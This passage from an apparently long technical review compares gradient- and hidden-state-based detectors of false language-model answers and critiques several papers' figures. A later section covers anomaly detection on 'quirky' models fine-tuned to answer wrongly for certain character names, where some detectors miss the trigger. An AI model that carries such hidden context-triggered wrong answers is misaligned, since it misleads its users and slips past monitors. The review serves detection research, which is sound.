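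Prototypes could easily pick up such differences. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the "correct" prototype mostly averages gradients for science questions, and the gradient for a new science question will resemble it because of the topic. Kamat and colleagues don't compare Grad Detect with a classifier that reads only the question's text, and they report no test that applies the prototypes and classifier from one dataset to another. They argue that similar accuracy on all four datasets suggests a signal that doesn't depend on the domain, but separate detectors could reach similar accuracy on each dataset using different patterns.

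Question types may not explain everything, though. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states from trivia questions, taken before the model began to answer. The probes also predicted whether the model would correctly answer other kinds of knowledge questions.

### Comparison with other detectors

Kamat and colleagues compare Grad Detect with six other methods on TriviaQA. The table averages their results over the eleven models.

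| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (the model judges its own correctness) | 51.3% | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 0.60 |
| Self-consistency (agreement among 5 answers) | 60.0% | 0.64 |
| Probe on last-layer hidden states | 67.8% | 0.73 |
| Confidence (highest token probability) | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings in 10 answers) | 71.4% | 0.78 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 74.9% | 0.82 |
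| Grad Detect, all layers | 75.8% | 0.84 |

Grad Detect has the highest accuracy and AUROC for every model. The paper's text gives its accuracy lead over semantic entropy, the strongest competitor, as 10 to 12 points, but the actual lead ranges from 3.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 5.8 points for Falcon3 1B.

The text is also wrong about hidden states. In the results Kamat and colleagues report, confidence, which is an output-level method, beats the hidden-state probe for all eleven models, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. They write instead that the probe beats all output-level methods by 2 to 6 points, and take this as confirmation that internal representations contain information about truth beyond the output. Only the gradient does better than the output in these results, and the probe's scores give no reason to look inside the model.

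The probe may not represent hidden-state methods fairly. It reads only the last layer, where SAPLMA had its lowest accuracy, while Grad Detect combines all layers. The probe follows *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which read the hidden state at the question's last token and found that deep layers worked best. Ji and colleagues' probe reached 82.6% accuracy on question answering with Llama 2 7B, compared with 65% to 71% for the probe tested against Grad Detect. However, they labeled a response only when three automatic measures agreed on its quality, which removes many doubtful cases and makes the task easier.

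Other evidence suggests that the baseline, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.77, is not unusually weak for this dataset. The end-of-question probes by Orgad and colleagues scored near the top of that range on TriviaQA. Grad Detect's AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86 are higher than those too, although the models and labels differ. The results favor the gradient method, but they can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of using every layer.

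### Which layers matter

According to Kamat and colleagues, the last five layers "concentrate over 97%" of the gradient signal that separates the classes. This percentage seems to come from dividing the accuracy with five layers by the accuracy with all of them. Guessing already gives 50%, so by the same calculation a coin toss would contain two thirds of the signal. A better measure is the share of the improvement over guessing that remains. For TriviaQA, averaged over the eleven models, the figures are:

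| Gradients used | Accuracy | Share of full accuracy | Share of improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 75.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Last five | 74.9% | 99% | 96% |
| First five | 73.7% | 97% | 92% |
| None (guessing) | 50.0% | 66% | 0% |

The last five layers are still almost sufficient, but so are the first five. The signal is therefore repeated throughout the network rather than concentrated at the end. In Ji and colleagues' experiments with hidden states, by contrast, early layers did poorly.

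The backward pass probably explains the difference, since even the gradients of the first five layers depend on computation in the whole network. For the same reason, removing some layers' gradients doesn't show where in the model an error originates, although Kamat and colleagues present their method as a way to learn this.

The individual results are suspiciously regular. In each of the eleven models, accuracy is exactly 0.2 points lower with the last 20 layers than with all of them, 0.5 points lower with the last 10, and 0.7 points lower with the first 20. The accuracy of separate classifiers, trained for models with different numbers of layers, should vary more than that.

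Two of these comparisons are impossible for one of the models, which has only 18 layers according to its developer's description, the Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon3-1B-Instruct* (2024). The first 20, the last 20 and all layers are therefore the same set, yet the reported accuracies are 73.6%, 74.1% and 74.3%. Random variation between training runs could produce such gaps in one model, but then it would be a strange coincidence for the gaps to be identical in the other ten.

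The differences between datasets are just as regular. For every model, accuracy is 0.3 or 0.4 points lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. Even if all 817 TruthfulQA questions counted towards the score, chance alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. Each model also gets different questions wrong. The paper doesn't report results for individual seeds or the number of test examples, which might have explained the pattern. Until someone repeats the experiments, the exact figures, including the lead of a few points over semantic entropy, deserve little weight.

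### Computing time

Kamat and colleagues report that Grad Detect takes 92 milliseconds per question for Qwen2.5 3B on an A100 GPU. The standard forward pass takes 45 milliseconds, the backward pass 38, computing the similarities 3 and running the small classifier 6. Using only the last five layers reduces the total to 68 milliseconds.

According to an appendix, processing 1,000 questions with a model of 3 billion parameters takes 2 to 4 hours on the same type of GPU. That is 7 to 14 seconds per question, or about 80 to 160 times as long as the earlier figure. Computing gradients for both fixed replies would only double the time. The longer figure may include generating the answers or storing the very large gradients, but the appendix lists only gradient extraction, averaging and similarity calculations as the main computational work. It is worth measuring the method's speed before using it.

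Kamat and colleagues also compare Grad Detect with sampling methods, putting self-consistency at 225 milliseconds and semantic entropy at 450, exactly five and ten times the time for one forward pass. But a model needs about one pass for every token it writes, so these figures would be right only for single-token answers. Ji and colleagues measured 3.37 seconds for Llama 2 7B to generate up to 50 tokens. If the 92-millisecond figure is correct, Grad Detect would add only a few percent to the time for an answer of that length, and its advantage over methods that generate five or ten answers would be much larger than Kamat and colleagues claim.

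## The size of the gradient as a measure of uncertainty

Grad Detect compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths. Some other methods ignore direction and use the size of the gradient for the model's own answer, for example "Sydney", as a score. A large gradient with respect to the weights means that a small change to the weights could clearly change the answer's probability, which suggests that training left the answer unsettled. This score requires choosing a threshold but not training a classifier.

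The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting uncertainty to indicate falsehoods: uncertain models tend to produce a plausible false answer instead of expressing uncertainty.

These gradient scores come from research on classifiers. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024), Wang and Ji average the gradient norm over all possible labels, weighting each label by its predicted probability. This average is an upper bound on the uncertainty one would measure by making small changes to the weights and comparing the predictions. A language model has too many possible answers to average over, so the newer methods use only the answer it gave.

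### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

Grünefeld and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. For example, "Name a city in Australia" has many correct answers, so even a model trained on everything written about Australia would spread its probability over them.

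To define the two kinds, they treat the weights $\theta$ as uncertain, since many different sets of weights are plausible given the training data. If $p_c$ is the probability of answer $c$ under one such set, the variance of the event that the answer is $c$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_c] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[p_c\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

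If half of the plausible sets of weights give "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. If every plausible set gives "Sydney" 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, but more data would help only in the first.

### From variance to the squared gradient norm

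Training produces a single set of weights, $\theta^*$, and nobody can afford to train a large model hundreds of times to see how much the results disagree. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore approximate the probability near $\theta^*$ by a straight line, using its gradient $g = \nabla_\theta\, p_c$:

$$p_c(\theta) \approx p_c(\theta^*) + g^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_c] \approx g^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\,g$$

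The covariance matrix describes how much each weight could vary and which weights vary together. For a model with a billion weights, it has $10^{18}$ entries. The second approximation, called isotropy, is that all weights vary independently with the same variance $v$. The matrix is then $v$ times the identity, and the epistemic uncertainty is $v\|g\|^2$. Since $v$ is the same for every question, the squared gradient norm alone gives the same ranking. The aleatoric uncertainty is estimated as $p_c(1-p_c)$ at $\theta^*$, which requires no gradient.

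A model with only two weights might give "Sydney" the probability $p = \sigma(2\theta_1+\theta_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At $\theta^* = (0.4, -0.6)$, this probability is 0.55. The gradient is $p(1-p)\,(2,1)$, or about $(0.50, 0.25)$, and its squared norm is 0.31. If each weight has a variance of 0.01, the probability has a variance of 0.0031 and a standard deviation of about 0.055. Other plausible weights would then typically give "Sydney" a probability between 0.49 and 0.61.

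Assuming isotropy can hide differences in uncertainty, because the squared gradient norm doesn't depend on the variances of the weights. In the example, if training had fixed the first weight closely (a variance of 0.001) and the second loosely (0.019), the variance of the probability would be 0.0014. With the two variances swapped, it would be 0.0047. The squared gradient norm is 0.31 in both cases.

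### The case for equal variances

The main argument for assuming isotropy is that the alternatives may be worse. Estimating the covariance requires the training data, which developers of large models seldom release. Using a substitute corpus makes the weights that matter for that corpus look better determined than the rest. Grünefeld and colleagues showed this effect with a small network that classifies points in concentric rings. The problem is symmetric, so the average uncertainty should be about the same in the top and bottom halves. The ratio between the halves was 1.06 with isotropy, 0.05 with a covariance estimated from the top half of the data, and 19 with one estimated from the bottom half.

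The distortion was much milder in a language model that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The isotropic assumption gave almost the same ranking of posts as a covariance computed from all topics, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Covariances computed from a single group of topics agreed less closely with the all-topics ranking (0.920 to 0.962), and one computed from a small representative sample agreed slightly more closely (0.984).

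They also argue that isotropy becomes more accurate as networks grow. The training data of a large network constrain its weights in relatively few directions. In the others, the weights keep the equal variances implied by weight decay, a standard training technique that penalises large weights. However, the gradient $g$ for a familiar question may lie mostly in the constrained directions, where the true variance is smallest, because the gradients of the training examples largely determine which directions are constrained. Assuming isotropy would then overstate the uncertainty on the most familiar questions.

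### Answers of several tokens

The probability of a whole text shrinks exponentially with its length, so Grünefeld and colleagues use the average probability of its $T$ tokens instead. If $g_t$ is the gradient for token $t$, the score becomes

$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_t \|g_t\|^2 + \sum_{t\neq s} g_t^{\top}g_s\Big)$$

which takes one backward pass for the whole answer. The second sum is positive if the same changes to the weights would make several tokens more likely, and negative if they would make some more likely and others less.

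Averaging makes the score depend on wording. In the two-weight example, the answer "Sydney" has a score of 0.31. Suppose the model instead writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with each word counted as one token. If the first five tokens are so predictable that their gradients are zero, the score falls to 0.31/36, or about 0.009, although the model is no more certain about the city.

### The check against Markov chain Monte Carlo

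For very small networks, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can measure epistemic uncertainty without either approximation. It draws many sets of weights in proportion to how plausible they are and compares their predictions. The rank correlation between this measurement and the squared gradient norm ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across the classification problems, and was highest where a straight line separates the classes and lowest for the concentric rings.

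Isotropy probably doesn't explain the low correlation of 0.44, since using a covariance estimated from the training data raised it only to 0.46. But on a nonlinear regression problem, the estimated covariance raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97.

With larger networks on the rings problem, the correlation fell from 0.97 at 12 weights to 0.66 at about 17,000, then recovered to 0.87 at a million. To test still larger networks, Grünefeld and colleagues replaced MCMC with variational inference, which fits a separate normal distribution to every weight. The rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or higher up to 67 million weights, but this is an easier test because variational inference itself assumes that the weights vary independently. The ordinary correlation fell from 0.79 at 266,000 weights to 0.70 at 67 million, which doesn't fit their description of a steadily improving trend. Language models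 have billions of weights, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation.

### Results on question answering

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not predict whether an answer is true. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this with compressed versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. A language model labeled the answers by comparing them with the reference answers. One baseline was P(True), in which the model is given several of its own sampled answers and estimates whether its original answer is correct. The others were semantic entropy and a simpler entropy that counts differently worded answers as distinct even if they mean the same thing. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four models.

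| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Simple entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric, $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic, squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric and epistemic combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined estimate has the best mean on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, only the gradient norm is near chance, although the paper's abstract describes the combined estimate that way. The combined estimate also requires some training, because a logistic regression learns from labeled answers how to weight its two parts.

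Most of the gradient size's performance comes from $p(1-p)$. Adding the gradient raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.027, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The gradient norm also behaves differently from model to model. For Phi-4, it scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA but only 0.42 on TriviaQA, the latter worse than guessing. When Grünefeld and colleagues fitted the logistic regression on three models and applied it to the fourth, the gradient norm's average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, so each model would need its own calibration with labeled answers. They conclude that this variation currently makes the method unreliable for individual answers. However, the method is fast, adding 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer on an H100 GPU, compared with 3 to 11 seconds for the baselines.

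They attribute the difference between the datasets to the type of question. On TriviaQA, a model may have memorised a fact or a distorted version of it and be equally confident either way, so its uncertainty should be a poor indicator of correctness. On TruthfulQA, the popular answer competes with the true one, which should make the model uncertain. A second gradient method can test this explanation.

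### SemGrad and questions with several correct answers

*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (2026) introduces SemGrad, which addresses a problem with gradients of the weights. Suppose a model perfectly matches the distribution $q$ of answers that people give. Its loss is then at a minimum, so the average gradient is zero:

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y) = 0$$

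If a question has only one correct answer, the sum has a single term and the gradient for that answer is zero. With several correct answers, the individual gradients can be nonzero as long as they cancel out in the sum. For example, one TruthfulQA question is what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. Suppose half of all people reply that nothing happens and half that the seeds pass through the digestive system. If each reply were one token, a perfect model would give each a probability of 0.5. The gradients at the logits would be $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for one reply and $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the other. Each has a norm of 0.71, which looks like uncertainty even though the model already matches the distribution of replies.

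SemGrad instead measures how sensitive a model's prediction is to the question. Someone who knows the capital of Australia gives the same answer however the question is phrased, so a model's prediction should also be stable under small changes to the question that preserve its meaning. This holds whether the question has one correct answer or many.

The method needs a hidden state that represents meaning rather than wording. To find one, SemGrad's developers used a language model to generate five paraphrases of each question. For every layer and token position, they calculated the average cosine similarity between hidden states of paraphrases and subtracted the average similarity between those of different questions. The difference, called the Semantic Preservation Score, would be 0.6 if paraphrases averaged 0.9 and different questions averaged 0.3.

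Within each model, one token position had the highest average score on all three datasets. For Mistral-Nemo it was the last token of the question, and for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 it was a formatting token that the chat template inserts after the question. The score was near zero in the lower layers and high in the upper half. SemGrad therefore uses the upper half of the layers at this position. It leaves out the last layer because later tokens can't attend to that layer's output.

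If $h$ contains these hidden states and the model's answer has the tokens $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{|h|}\,\Big\|\,\nabla_h \sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t \log p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\Big\|_1$$

where $|h|$ is the number of entries and $\|\cdot\|_1$ the sum of their absolute values. The weight $\omega_t$ is the entropy of the prediction at token $t$, which reduces the influence of predictable words such as "the". It also reduces the influence of a confidently predicted wrong name.

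Hidden states with high preservation scores gave better detection results in both models examined. But the gradient norm still covers every direction in which the hidden state could change, including some that alter the question's meaning. The answer should change if the question moves from Australia towards Austria, so a large gradient may partly reflect the answer's proper dependence on the question rather than uncertainty.

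### SemGrad's accuracy and cost

The developers tested SemGrad on short answers by the three models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters. They compared it with ExGrad and ParaGrad, which use gradients with respect to the weights in the final matrix. ExGrad uses the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and ParaGrad adds SemGrad's entropy weights. HybridGrad combines ParaGrad and SemGrad, relying more on SemGrad when the model's predictions have high entropy. SAR, the strongest earlier method, samples several answers and gives more weight to the relevant words. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three models.

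| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| SAR | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| ExGrad | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| ParaGrad | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| SemGrad | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| HybridGrad | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

As expected from the argument about multiple answers, SemGrad scores about 3 points higher than ParaGrad on TruthfulQA, where many questions have several valid answers, and about 2 points lower on TriviaQA.

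On SciQ and TriviaQA, no gradient beats the plain log-probability of the answer by more than about a point. For gradients of the final matrix, the reason is simple. If the answer is a single token $t$ and the final hidden state is $h$, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to

$$\|p-e_t\|_1\,\|h\|_1 = 2\,(1-p_t)\,\|h\|_1$$

The size of the gradient is twice the total probability that the model gave to all other tokens, multiplied by the size of the hidden state. It is close to an ordinary confidence score.

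Llama 3.1 8B took 0.15 seconds to answer a TruthfulQA question on an A100 GPU. SemGrad added 0.20 seconds, semantic entropy 0.58 and SAR 0.55. Grünefeld and colleagues report a much larger advantage for their own method, a factor of 46 to 107. SemGrad could be faster, because its current code computes gradients for every token of the question but uses only one. It needs about as much memory as a training step. Its developers expect it to do worse on long answers, where many correct or uninformative tokens would dilute the gradient.

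### Is uncertainty uninformative on factual recall?

Confidence and correctness seem to be related on TriviaQA, since every uncertainty score there would otherwise be near 0.5. In the SemGrad experiments, all the scores in the table are between 0.79 and 0.85 on TriviaQA. They are lower on TruthfulQA, the reverse of what Grünefeld and colleagues' explanation suggests. Confidence and semantic entropy also did far better than guessing in Kamat and colleagues' TriviaQA comparison, though not as well as their trained classifier. Even in Grünefeld and colleagues' own results, $p(1-p)$ scored 0.60 on both datasets.

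Something else must have lowered their TriviaQA scores, because semantic entropy also did worse than in SemGrad's experiment, reaching 0.55 rather than 0.80. The two studies used different models and different ways of labeling answers, and either difference could have contributed.

The choice of gradient may also matter. Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the probability $p$, while ExGrad, ParaGrad and SemGrad differentiate $\log p$. In the two-weight example, the squared norms are:

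| Probability of the answer | Gradient of $p$ | Gradient of $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011 | 4.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The gradient of $p$ is small for a wild guess as well as for a confident answer. This follows from the definition, since an answer may have a low probability under all plausible weights. But a detector that treats answers with small scores as true would accept the guess. TriviaQA contains many obscure names, which a model may well guess with low probability. Computing both gradients on the same answers would show how much this matters.

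### Confident falsehoods

Both studies measure how confident a model is in an answer, and a model can be confident in a false answer. Training lowers the loss on the training text, whether or not that text is true. Suppose that 99% of the texts completing "The capital of Australia is" continued with "Sydney" and 1% with "Canberra". A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the loss at the logits would have a norm of 0.014 with "Sydney" as the target and 1.40 with "Canberra". A detector that flags large gradients would therefore accept the false answer and reject the true one.

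A better approximation would not solve this. With enough such text, every plausible set of weights would favor "Sydney", so even an exact calculation of epistemic uncertainty would give a value near zero. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about what the training data imply, and the data can be wrong. Wang and Ji observe that gradients often approach zero on inputs like the training data, and this applies equally to common misconceptions.

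TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that invite such misconceptions, which may be why SemGrad scores only 0.70 on it, compared with 0.82 on TriviaQA. The variety of valid answers to its questions could also lower the score, although SemGrad's design should reduce that effect. Testing SemGrad on questions that invite a misconception but have only one acceptable answer would help separate the two causes.

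Models can also give false answers with high certainty even when they are able to produce the correct one, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents. Some of these errors recur consistently across settings, so they are not random. Existing techniques for reducing hallucinations had limited effect on them. *HACK* (2025) separates such cases from ignorance by first checking whether a model consistently answers a direct question correctly. If it does, *HACK* then looks for prompts with the same meaning that lead the model to a false answer.

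SemGrad can miss an answer that changes from true to false when someone rephrases the question, even though such a change violates its assumption of stability. The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes around one phrasing. If the model is confident in its answer to each phrasing, the gradient can be small for both, and sampling more answers to the same prompt would mostly repeat the error. Comparing answers to several paraphrases would be a more direct test.

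Deliberate lies pose a similar problem, because a model can have little uncertainty about a false answer it has learned to give. The next section includes gradient norms from models fine-tuned to answer wrongly in particular contexts.

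## Gradients and hidden states compared on the same models

Grad Detect outperformed a probe that used only the last layer's hidden states, while in EGH's ablation the gradient added little to the hidden states. A fairer comparison would use the same models, examples and scoring method for both signals. Two research projects come close to this, but neither was designed to detect false answers, although one used models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts.

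### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced twelve datasets of questions with two possible answers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on prompts that each name a character, so that the models answer correctly for "Alice" but follow an unreliable rule for "Bob". For example, Bob thinks a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants if it lies in one of the ten most populous countries, so he is right about Delhi and wrong about Sydney. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In natural language inference (NLI), where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, Bob only checks whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

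Mallen and colleagues found that a detector could recognise Bob's prompts with an AUROC of about 0.95, but it may only have been responding to the absence of "Alice". EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the project, made the test harder by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on each dataset with one set of names for the accurate character and another for the unreliable one. It dropped two datasets, on authors and capitals, because the model began to overfit before it had learned to treat the two sets of names differently.

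The researchers fitted each detector only on trusted examples, which were questions from the easiest quarter of a dataset, each with one of four accurate names. They tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, with twelve new names from each group. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. The detector has no examples of Bob's rule to learn from, so it can only flag whatever differs from the trusted examples, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection.

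### Attribution patching

Some of the detectors use hidden states, and others use attribution patching, Neel Nanda's technique for estimating how much each part of the network contributes to an answer. EleutherAI applied it to attention heads, the units in an attention block that separately gather information from earlier tokens. Mistral 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

To measure a head's contribution exactly, one could replace its output with its average output, run the model again and see how the answer changes. That takes 1,024 extra runs per question. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one forward and one backward pass:

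1. Run the model on the question and compute $S = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".
2. Backpropagate $S$ to the output $a$ of every head.
3. Multiply each gradient by the change from the actual output to the average output $\bar a$:

$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a head's output is (2, 1), its average is (0.5, 1.5) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). Replacing the output with the average changes it by (−1.5, 0.5), so the estimated effect is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7. The replacement would lower "Yes" relative to "No" by about 0.7, so the head pushes the model toward "Yes" on this question. The estimate treats the network as linear near its current state, so it can be inaccurate for large changes.

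Nothing in this procedure requires the reference answer. The derivative of $S$ with respect to the logits is +1 at "Yes", −1 at "No" and 0 elsewhere, whatever the question and whichever answer is correct. In the notation of the section on leakage, and again leaving out the final normalisation, the gradient at layer $l$ of the last position is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial h^l} = J_l^{\top}(w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}})$$

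Only $J_l$ varies between questions, and it depends only on the model and the text. Computing the gradient therefore requires no labels, although someone still has to confirm that the trusted examples are normal.

EleutherAI also tried several variants. One replaces only the part of each head's output that lies along the ten directions in which that output varies most. Another, the gradient norm, leaves out the change in output and records only the length of each head's gradient. A third, called probe shift, estimates how the interventions would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

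### Measuring how unusual an example is

Each type of feature needs a score for how far a new example $x$ lies from the trusted ones. One option is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the trusted examples and $\Sigma$ their covariance. It measures distance relative to normal variation. If the trusted examples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and as 5 in the second. Another option, the local outlier factor, checks whether an example has fewer close neighbors than those neighbors have themselves.

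A second group of scores also uses statistics of the whole test set, without labels. The best of these relies on directions in which the test examples vary much more than the trusted ones. It works well when anomalies are common and all of one kind, as they are here, but might miss a new type of anomaly the first time it occurs.

### Results with Mistral 7B

Without test-set statistics, the best hidden-state detector had a mean AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.852 for the best attribution variant and 0.850 for the two feature types concatenated. With test-set statistics, hidden states reached 0.936 and the gradient norm 0.688.

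EleutherAI gives no result for hidden states on squaring, where attribution did well, so the hidden-state averages of 0.871 and 0.936 cover only the other nine datasets. On those nine, the best attribution variant averages 0.839 and the gradient norm 0.680. The arithmetic row below shows the average for addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition.

| Dataset | Hidden states | Attribution | Hidden states, with test-set statistics | Gradient norm, with test-set statistics |
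|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (4 datasets) | 1.000 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.797 | 1.000 | 0.798 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.988 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.817 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.939 | 0.814 | 0.889 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.637 | 0.341 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 | 0.975 | 0.486 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.871 | 0.839 | 0.936 | 0.680 |

Detection from hidden states is almost perfect on six of the nine datasets. The clear exception is NLI, where even the simple gradient norm does better. EleutherAI doesn't explain this, but Bob's rule may barely change the hidden states on this task while changing which attention heads determine the answer. The gradient would then contain information that a distance between hidden states misses.

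No detector performed well on SciQ. Over 95% of the easy questions used for fitting had the answer "true", while over 95% of the hard test questions had the answer "false". On questions where Bob's answer differs from the correct one, the AUROC falls below 0.5, to 0.42 for hidden states and 0.37 for attribution. A likely reason is that Bob's wrong answers are nearly always "true", like the answers in the trusted examples, so they look more normal than the correct ones. The imbalance can't be the only cause, because hidden states worked well on the population dataset, which had a similar imbalance.

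On sentiment, most attribution detectors did worse than guessing. Hidden states reached 0.975 with test-set statistics but only 0.687 without them.

Since each signal succeeds on some datasets where the other fails, combining them should help. Choosing the better of the first two columns for each dataset would give an average of 0.927, but the choice requires labeled anomalies. When the features are concatenated, the hidden states seem to dominate. The concatenated features scored 0.468 on NLI, while the attribution features alone scored 0.908. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over all entries, so 4,096 activations can easily outweigh 32 estimated effects. Averaging the two detectors' scores instead gave 0.909 on NLI but lowered the result on hemispheres to 0.851.

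### Unusual answers and false answers

These detectors look for an unusual way of answering, whether or not the answer is false. When Bob's rule leads him to say that Delhi has more than 30,000 inhabitants, the answer is true, but the detector is supposed to flag it. The best hidden-state detector without test-set statistics had an AUROC of 0.866 on questions where the two characters agree and 0.856 where they disagree, so it flagged Bob's true answers about as well as his false ones. If the model gets a hard question wrong while answering as Alice, that false answer counts as normal in the test.

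EleutherAI also tried a probe closer to a truth detector, trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. When EleutherAI used the probe's score to recognise Bob's prompts, the mean AUROC was only 0.642. The probe did well on populations (0.912) and hemispheres (0.842) but was close to chance on most other datasets.

Mallen and colleagues had tested truth more directly, using only hidden states. They trained probes to predict the correct answer on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, averaged over models and datasets. A probe trained on Bob's labels reached 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87 on those prompts. So the hidden states still contained much of the information about the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's answer. There is no matching result for gradients,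 so the quirky models don't show which signal detects falsehood better.

### Results with Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers had kept another model, Llama 3.1 8B, aside to validate their methods. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that detection worked about as well as before on arithmetic but poorly on all the other datasets. The final paper, by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gives these mean AUROCs for detectors without test-set statistics:

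| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

With the same scoring method, attribution does slightly better in Mistral and hidden states do clearly better in Llama. The first figure for Mistral is lower here than in the earlier update, where it was 0.871, possibly because it comes from a single layer. For hemispheres, for example, the paper gives 0.796 at layer 25 and no combined score, while the update gave 0.988 for all layers together. The paper also lists different excluded datasets, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

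One reason for the poor results is that Llama learned Bob's rules less well. On NLI, SciQ and hemispheres, it did not learn to answer the test questions differently for the two characters, which left little to detect. It did learn this on populations and sentiment, but the highest AUROCs of any detector there were still only 0.581 and 0.741.

Detection depended strongly on how far apart the hidden states for the two characters were. The researchers measured this as the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the total variance:

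$$\text{separation} = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The detector on hidden states never performed well when the separation was below 0.01. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral. A model can therefore use an unreliable rule to answer without its hidden states moving far from their normal range.

Attribution seems to measure something different from hidden states. Across datasets and layers, AUROCs correlated at 0.97 between two hidden-state detectors, but at 0.60 between a hidden-state detector and an attribution detector. Johnston and colleagues also found several cases in which hidden states did no better than guessing and attribution did modestly better, but few cases of the reverse. On sentiment in Llama, attribution was substantially better, the opposite of the result in Mistral. But nobody could have predicted from the trusted examples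 alone which signal would work. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that no attribution method consistently outperformed methods that use only activations. The group later made this work a lower priority.

### A comparison on fifteen other tasks

Drechsel and Herbold published a more controlled comparison, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, in September 2026. They tested ten models with up to 9 billion parameters on fifteen tasks, such as detecting whether a pronoun is male or female. Unlike EleutherAI, they used labeled examples of what they wanted to detect.

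They describe each concept through pairs of words that could fill the same place in a text, such as "he" and "she" before "realized then that something needed to change". For the word in the original text, they compute a signal $F_i$, and for the alternative a signal $A_i$. The simplest of their methods averages the differences:

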